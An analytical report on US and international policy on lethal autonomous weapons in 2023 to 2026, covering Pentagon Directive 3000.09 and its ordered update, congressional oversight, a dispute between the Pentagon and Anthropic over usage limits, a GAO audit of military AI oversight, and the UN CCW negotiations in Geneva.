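The Pentagon described the rewrite as modest. In an article reprinted by ASDNews (*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023), it said the core of the directive had not changed and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the directive, mentioned "dramatic advances in technology" and wanted the United States to lead in safety as well as in new weapons (Edwards, *DOD Updates Autonomy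 in Weapon Systems Directive*, 2023). An unnamed official expected AI to play a growing role in weapons but said that not every autonomous weapon would use it (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*, 2023).

Michael Horowitz, who had studied automation bias as an academic, was by then running the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), he said one aim of the update was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive the same way. Developers had some reason to want this, since a company that wrongly believes the Pentagon bans autonomous weapons will not propose one. Clearer language could therefore lead to more of these weapons without any change in the rules.

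Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty that guarantees human control over the use of force, considered the new version inadequate. Horowitz described a procedure that should keep unreliable weapons out of service, but it would not satisfy a campaigner who thinks machines should never select people as targets, because it lets three officials approve weapons that do so. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive at any time, as it did in 2023, whereas a treaty would bind later governments for as long as they remained parties to it.

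### The update that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed schedule for the first time.

The deadline for the update was 3 September. No report of a new directive had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 version was probably still in force. The Pentagon could have finished the update without announcing it, and the memorandum also requires a classified annex on sensitive matters. Congress would probably learn of a change before the public, because the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive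 and explain the reasons.

The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines to mean that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. It doesn't direct the Pentagon to remove human approval from anything. A drone like Russia's later V2Us, which had no modem, would have trouble meeting the controllability standard in flight. An official could still argue that studying the results and correcting the software before the next mission is enough to meet it.

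Other parts of the text point towards fewer checks. The White House criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and it tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Officials who dislike the senior review could call it one of those barriers. They could also shorten the review, or widen the defensive exemptions again, without changing the phrase about human judgement that most public debate focuses on.

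The memorandum also accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This is close to the situation Robert Work worried about in 2016, but the memorandum does not conclude that Americans should give machines as much authority as their rivals do. It cites the rivals' conduct as a reason to move faster and contrasts it with how the United States intends to behave.

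### Questions from Congress

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks of a new directive, and asked six sets of questions. They covered friendly fire, enemies who might manipulate a weapon's software, and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. One question was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new drone organisation, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

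Most of the letter concerns military interests. Gallego warned that an accident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces, and that an enemy might provoke an accident for that purpose. His warning is a version of the objection that armies have their own reasons to keep control. It is probably more persuasive in the Pentagon than an appeal to human dignity, but it does less to protect people in countries where the United States has no bases.

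Congress has so far asked for information more than it has set limits. The Congressional Research Service lists two recent requirements. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires the defense secretary to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 added a section to federal law, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it grants a waiver. If members of Congress made the annual reports public, readers could learn whether the senior review has ever approved an offensive weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

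### Limits set by AI companies

Companies can also restrict how the military uses their software. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over several issues, including the use of the company's AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the company asked a federal appeals court in October to rehear its case against the label.

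The directive allows such weapons if senior officials approve them, so a supplier that forbids this use is stricter than the government. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already called for models without usage rules that could limit lawful military applications. The White House memorandum of June went further, requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on.

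The stated reason is to protect American troops, who could lose a tool in the middle of a war. This concern about dependence on suppliers would apply equally to software that plans fuel deliveries. The dispute shows that officials were unwilling to let a private company set a limit that their own policy leaves to three senior officials, but it does not show that the Pentagon had a particular autonomous weapon in mind.

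### When command software picks the target

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it seems to leave out Maven, the software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab for attack. The 2023 version has several specific testing rules for AI inside weapons but none for software that only advises, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is only partly right in reporting that the directive has no specific testing rules for AI.

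The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon could cover software as well as aircraft, but officials apply it to drones and munitions. CSIS argues that this focus is too narrow because command software is taking over the work of combining sensor data, finding targets and assigning weapons to them. It expects this software to decide on strikes soon without an operator, and a review that examines only the drone would miss that decision.

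Suppose command software picks a truck and sends its position to a drone, which attacks without anyone's approval. The drone by itself fits neither of the directive's definitions: it isn't autonomous, because it did not select the truck, and it isn't semi-autonomous, because no operator did. Treating the drone and the command software as a single weapon system would solve the problem, but the directive contains no instruction for reviewers to do so. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary.

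CSIS would count as an autonomous weapon any "agent", in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover the truck example but leave Minab outside the directive. CSIS also says the directive should apply to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is a far wider test. It could cover Maven, which only recommends targets, and perhaps a program that tells analysts which pictures to look at first. Hundreds of programs could then go to three busy officials.

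How soon this becomes urgent depends on software the United States was still building. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal, long-term programme and in effect the basis of the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces. CSIS points out that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and cannot yet direct thousands of drones in real time. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines were each building their own systems on top of Maven or alongside it. CSIS wants to replace this patchwork with a government-owned system with AI at its core, because it thinks people will be unable to keep up with the amount of data and the pace of decisions.

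That last claim applies the tool-to-agent argument to headquarters, where it is more plausible than in the piloting of an FPV drone. A commander can approve one strike in a few seconds, but no person can match a thousand drones to a thousand possible targets, so software has to do most of the matching. A staff could still approve the matches in batches, but they would give each target very little attention.

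### The office that checks military AI

Whether the written rules restrain anyone depends partly on the people who apply them. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The audit covers far more than weapons, but it is relevant here because the 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to follow the Responsible AI plan. It is also relevant because the office in charge of that plan issues guidance on testing AI in weapons and has a seat on the group that supports the senior review.

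That office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its officials thought more hiring was unlikely during a reorganisation, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). As of April, almost four years after the Pentagon adopted the plan, 29 of its 64 tasks were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

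GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. Four answered that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use. The directive requires such monitoring for the autonomous weapons that go through senior review. The projects included automatic target recognition, but most of the published findings don't separate weapons from other software. GAO warns that ten projects, out of at least 378, can't show how common these gaps are.

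The council's lapse resembles the fading checks in Hendrycks's scenario, but a race with a rival did not cause it. Officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including tools for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. Some of the work that displaced the council was thus meant to make AI safer. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

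### From Replicator to a drone command

The organisations that buy drones grew quickly in the same years. In August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) wrote that the programme might force the Pentagon to decide sooner how far to trust such weapons.

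The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025. According to CSIS, it started with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, 240 times as much. The request shows how much the department wanted to expand the group, though Congress may not appropriate that amount. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth also created a position for managing all unmanned systems, which reports directly to the department's leadership.

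On 30 September 2026, Hegseth went further and announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), on a level with the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. An internal memo dated 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

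The command's name suggests more independence for machines than its approved mission, which is to build and sustain unmanned forces that are cheap and available in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange". Hegseth compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated armoured French knights at Agincourt. Each drone could have its own pilot, but with enough drones the United States could run short of operators, as Ukraine has, which would add to the pressure to automate.

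None of this changes the approval rules in the 2023 directive, which bar a combatant commander from using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires senior review unless the reviewers have approved it. But the new command could affect the outcome of reviews. Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of an armed service, including weapons development, so the same commander might request an autonomous weapon, build it and send it into combat. The main check would be three officials elsewhere in the Pentagon, who can ask for a waiver.

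### Whether officials blame rivals or slow humans

Officials have given different reasons for different changes, and few of them concern the time a person needs to approve an attack.

| Change | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|
| Directive of 2023 | New technology, reorganisation, security environment, clearer language |
| Update ordered in June 2026 | Competitors' progress, slow adoption of AI |
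| Limits on AI suppliers | Tools that nobody can withdraw in wartime |
| Faster counter-drone work, October 2026 | A fast-moving threat |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Cheap drones in large numbers |

When officials talk about speed, they usually mean how fast the Pentagon can buy and deploy equipment. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force contrasted a "fast-moving threat" with a "slow-moving bureaucracy." Bureaucratic delays last months or years, and the Pentagon could halve the time it takes to buy a drone without changing the ten seconds a pilot might take to confirm a target. The main provision that addresses human slowness is the exemption for time-critical attacks, which has been in the directive since 2012.

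Rivals are mentioned more often, but usually in conditional statements. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is still roughly Work's position from 2016. By 2026, Ukraine had published evidence that Russia was using drones that select their own targets, so an official could already argue that this condition had been met. The June memorandum comes close to that argument, and a published update of the directive would show whether the Pentagon had acted on it.

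The American record is also evidence against the prediction that practice changes before the rules. The Pentagon wrote a procedure for approving offensive autonomous weapons in 2012, but by 2026 there was still no public report that it had deployed one. Any deployments may have been secret, or the software may not have been good enough to pass the review. The United States has also not fought an enemy that could jam its drones on the scale seen in Ukraine, so its commanders have had much less reason to request autonomous weapons.

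## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could limit rival armies at the same time, unlike the Pentagon's directive. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing a document, without deciding whether it will be binding.

### How one country can stop a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention to which states add protocols on particular weapons. The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, each of which binds only the countries that join it. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the official documents.

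The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Their latest protocol, agreed in 2003, covers unexploded munitions left behind after a war. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) links the lack of a new protocol since then to the consensus practice. Magnus Løvold works for the Lex International Fund, which wants a treaty. His articles are partisan, but they are the most detailed public account of the closed meetings.

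A country can use its veto without rejecting a proposal outright. It can hold up the agenda for days or ask for square brackets around a phrase to mark it as disputed. Countries that want an agreement then have a reason to give up the phrase.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, affirming that international humanitarian law (the rules for fighting a war) applies to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer their accountability to machines. The principles did not ban anything or define human control.

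In 2023 the group received its first three-year mandate. The United Nations record describes its task as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument". Diplomats call almost any formal document an instrument, so the elements could become part of a treaty or of voluntary guidelines. The work took until September 2026, although *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, notes that the parties wanted it done by the end of 2025 if possible.

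The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gathered the proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, so it would leave out terminal guidance.

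Much of the argument was about a requirement for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, wording as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". In early 2026, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, one delegation wanted to ban any system that did not allow such control or whose behaviour was unpredictable. Others complained that the text no longer included agreed language on predictability and reliability. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs until nobody objected.

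The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported the same day that American and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement on rules.

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary, the report asks states to operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and to set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. It also asks them to be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible, and to guard against biased data and automation bias.

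These measures address who selects the target, how late a person can abort an attack, and how long and how widely a weapon may search, but the qualifications weaken them considerably. A Russian official could argue, for example, that stopping a V2U without a modem was not feasible. The line about command is close to one of the 2019 principles, so seven years of work added little on that point.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly restated general principles of law. It wanted two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second had wide support, but the final text did not include it.

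### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no country has a veto there. But its resolutions on disarmament are not binding, and it cannot order the CCW's parties to negotiate.

On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on those parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. In December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed resolution 79/62, which passed by 166 to 3. That resolution only arranged consultations in New York, so the United States and Israel may have objected to the stronger request in 2026 without changing their views on the weapons.

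The 163 votes also overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" and a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for it.

### The proposals for November

Three proposals were under consideration before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of discussing them again. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, released a draft mandate on 23 October that allowed two years.

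The United States proposed a voluntary document in a working paper of 4 November. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military operations changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| | Document | Deadline | Meeting days |
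|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Voluntary document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### Five days and a night in Geneva

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the rights of observers. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) reports that the delegates continued informally to get around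 the Russian veto. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, so the number of firm supporters was probably lower. However, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), also puts support at about 100 states.

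*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then gradually weakened. Most delegations had backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

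After midnight, the treaty's supporters accepted a document with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2.00, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3.30 the draft contained neither. Negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 on Saturday morning.

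According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries favouring rules had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. That fear gave Russia an advantage, since Russia had little to lose if the conference failed.

### What the parties agreed

The expert group's main task under the new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which read the adopted final document, the instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

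This is some progress, because the experts may now write a document, while their previous mandate let them work only on its elements. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the result but conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

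The deadline has limited value because the group must adopt its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop it from recommending a protocol in 2028. The mandate also doesn't require any army to change what it does before then.

### Makers, buyers and their positions

Some of the main producers of these weapons voted against the October resolution, but producing them is only loosely related to voting against it.

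| Country | Relevant weapons | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Fielded the V2U, which probably selects its own targets | Voted against; refused to "negotiate" in Geneva |
| United States | Uses the Phalanx; no confirmed offensive autonomous weapon | Voted against; wants a voluntary document |
| Israel | Home of the Harpy's and Harop's maker | Voted against; opposes binding rules |
| Turkey | Home of the Kargu-2's maker | Not among the votes against; reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva |
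| China | Bought the Harpy | Abstained |
| India | Bought the Harpy | Not among the votes against |
| Ukraine | Middle-strike drones with software that finds targets | Not among the votes against |

Turkey's position shows that a country's vote in New York is a poor guide to what it will do in Geneva. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Turkey, Britain, Japan and South Korea had resisted binding rules alongside the United States and Israel, but none of the first four voted against the October resolution.

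China has long expressed support in principle for a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2022 working paper defined "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, hardly any drone in Ukraine qualifies, and China could join the ban while keeping almost every weapon its army might want. The V2U without a modem comes closer than most, but there is no evidence that it learns in flight.

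India voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the CCW, where it has a veto, is the right place for the discussion.

Ukraine has more practical experience with these drones than almost any other country, but it was not among the leading countries on either side in Geneva. Its officials were already discussing looser rules in June, and a binding treaty would remove that option in the middle of a war.

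### Whether competition explains the objections

Few governments openly argue that they need autonomous weapons because a rival will have them. Russia mostly argues that existing law is enough. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) quotes its foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, calling it "premature" to say that the time had come for restrictions. Russia comes closer to citing military advantage in a 2024 working paper, where, according to JURIST, it asks the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States also cites changing military operations when it argues for flexibility, but it doesn't name a competitor.

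The argument about existing law has some merit. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians, so the Russian operators who reportedly sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia probably broke it whether or not software chose the final target. Supporters of a treaty reply that states wrote those rules for human decisions. A commander who sends a drone to search a busy supply road for trucks must take precautions. But the law doesn't specify how long the drone may search or whether anyone has to confirm what it finds, and a protocol could settle both questions.

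The lack of definitions is a weaker reason for delaying negotiations than it once was. The experts' September report describes the weapons it covers and excludes attacks in which a person decides on the specific target and the timing. During negotiations, states could still argue about borderline cases, such as the scattered tank formation that troubles readers of the Pentagon's directive.

Japan makes the argument about rivals most clearly. Its government told the UN in May 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. But it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones, and argued that in a severe security environment the rules would work only if all the relevant countries took part, including those with advanced technology. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which supports this reasoning, adds that a protocol without China, Russia and North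 Korea would bind Japan but not its neighbours. This argument resembles Robert Work's position in 2016.

Japan also shows that diplomatic positions and military conduct are separate matters. It resisted binding rules while promising not to build the most autonomous weapons. Another country could vote for negotiations while its army buys drones that select targets. The votes show what rules governments want, or at least what rules they want others to believe they want, but they are not evidence of restraint in battle.

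Competition explains Russia's conduct less well than it might seem to. A protocol would bind only the countries that joined, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. If it cared only about military advantage, it should have welcomed a treaty that stopped European armies from building autonomous weapons. Russia may instead have feared that a widely accepted ban would damage its reputation or make components harder to buy. It may also have wanted to keep its veto over the subject.

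The American vote may also reflect a general objection to UN disarmament resolutions, whatever weapon they cover. On the same day in October, the United States was the only country to oppose a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which passed with 178 votes in favour.

Arms producers also disagree among themselves. France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. Pakistan, which has a heavily armed rival in India, has called for a ban since 2013. Rivalry can apparently make a treaty more attractive to the side that expects to fall behind.

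### What Trump and Xi said

The United States and China also discussed the subject directly, in Shenzhen in November 2026. After the talks, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

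Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

Even if put in writing, Bessent's version would require little, because a commander can be involved in a decision without choosing the individual target. The Chinese phrase is about AI in general and doesn't mention target selection. Either government could test the other's sincerity by proposing a narrower promise, for example that a person will select every human target, but checking that promise would still be difficult.

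### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite this ban because it shows that the CCW can prohibit a weapon despite requiring consensus, and that states can act before a weapon becomes common.

The laser ban was narrow, however. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, including rangefinders and target designators, and the protocol does not cover blindness that results incidentally from their legitimate use. Soldiers also had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, so armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. Ukraine and Russia, by contrast, both have strong reasons to want drones that keep working after jamming cuts the link. The laser rule was also easier to apply because a blinding laser is designed to blind, whereas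 the same drone can strike on a pilot's command one day and select its own target the next.

The precedent of the laser protocol suggests that a narrow ban has better prospects than a broad one. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people would still let armies automate attacks on missiles, radars and drones, where speed helps most. It also resembles the limit Ukraine has reportedly set for itself. But soldiers on foot are important targets in Ukraine, so even this ban would take away more military advantage than the laser protocol did.

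States that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside the CCW. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that they could make a formal proposal under the convention if consensus failed. After the conference, Løvold concluded that serious supporters would have to go elsewhere. Other governments agreed treaties outside the CCW on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both times after disappointing talks under the CCW. China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.

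A treaty among willing states could still discourage production and make exports harder, but it would have the least effect where competition is strongest. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.
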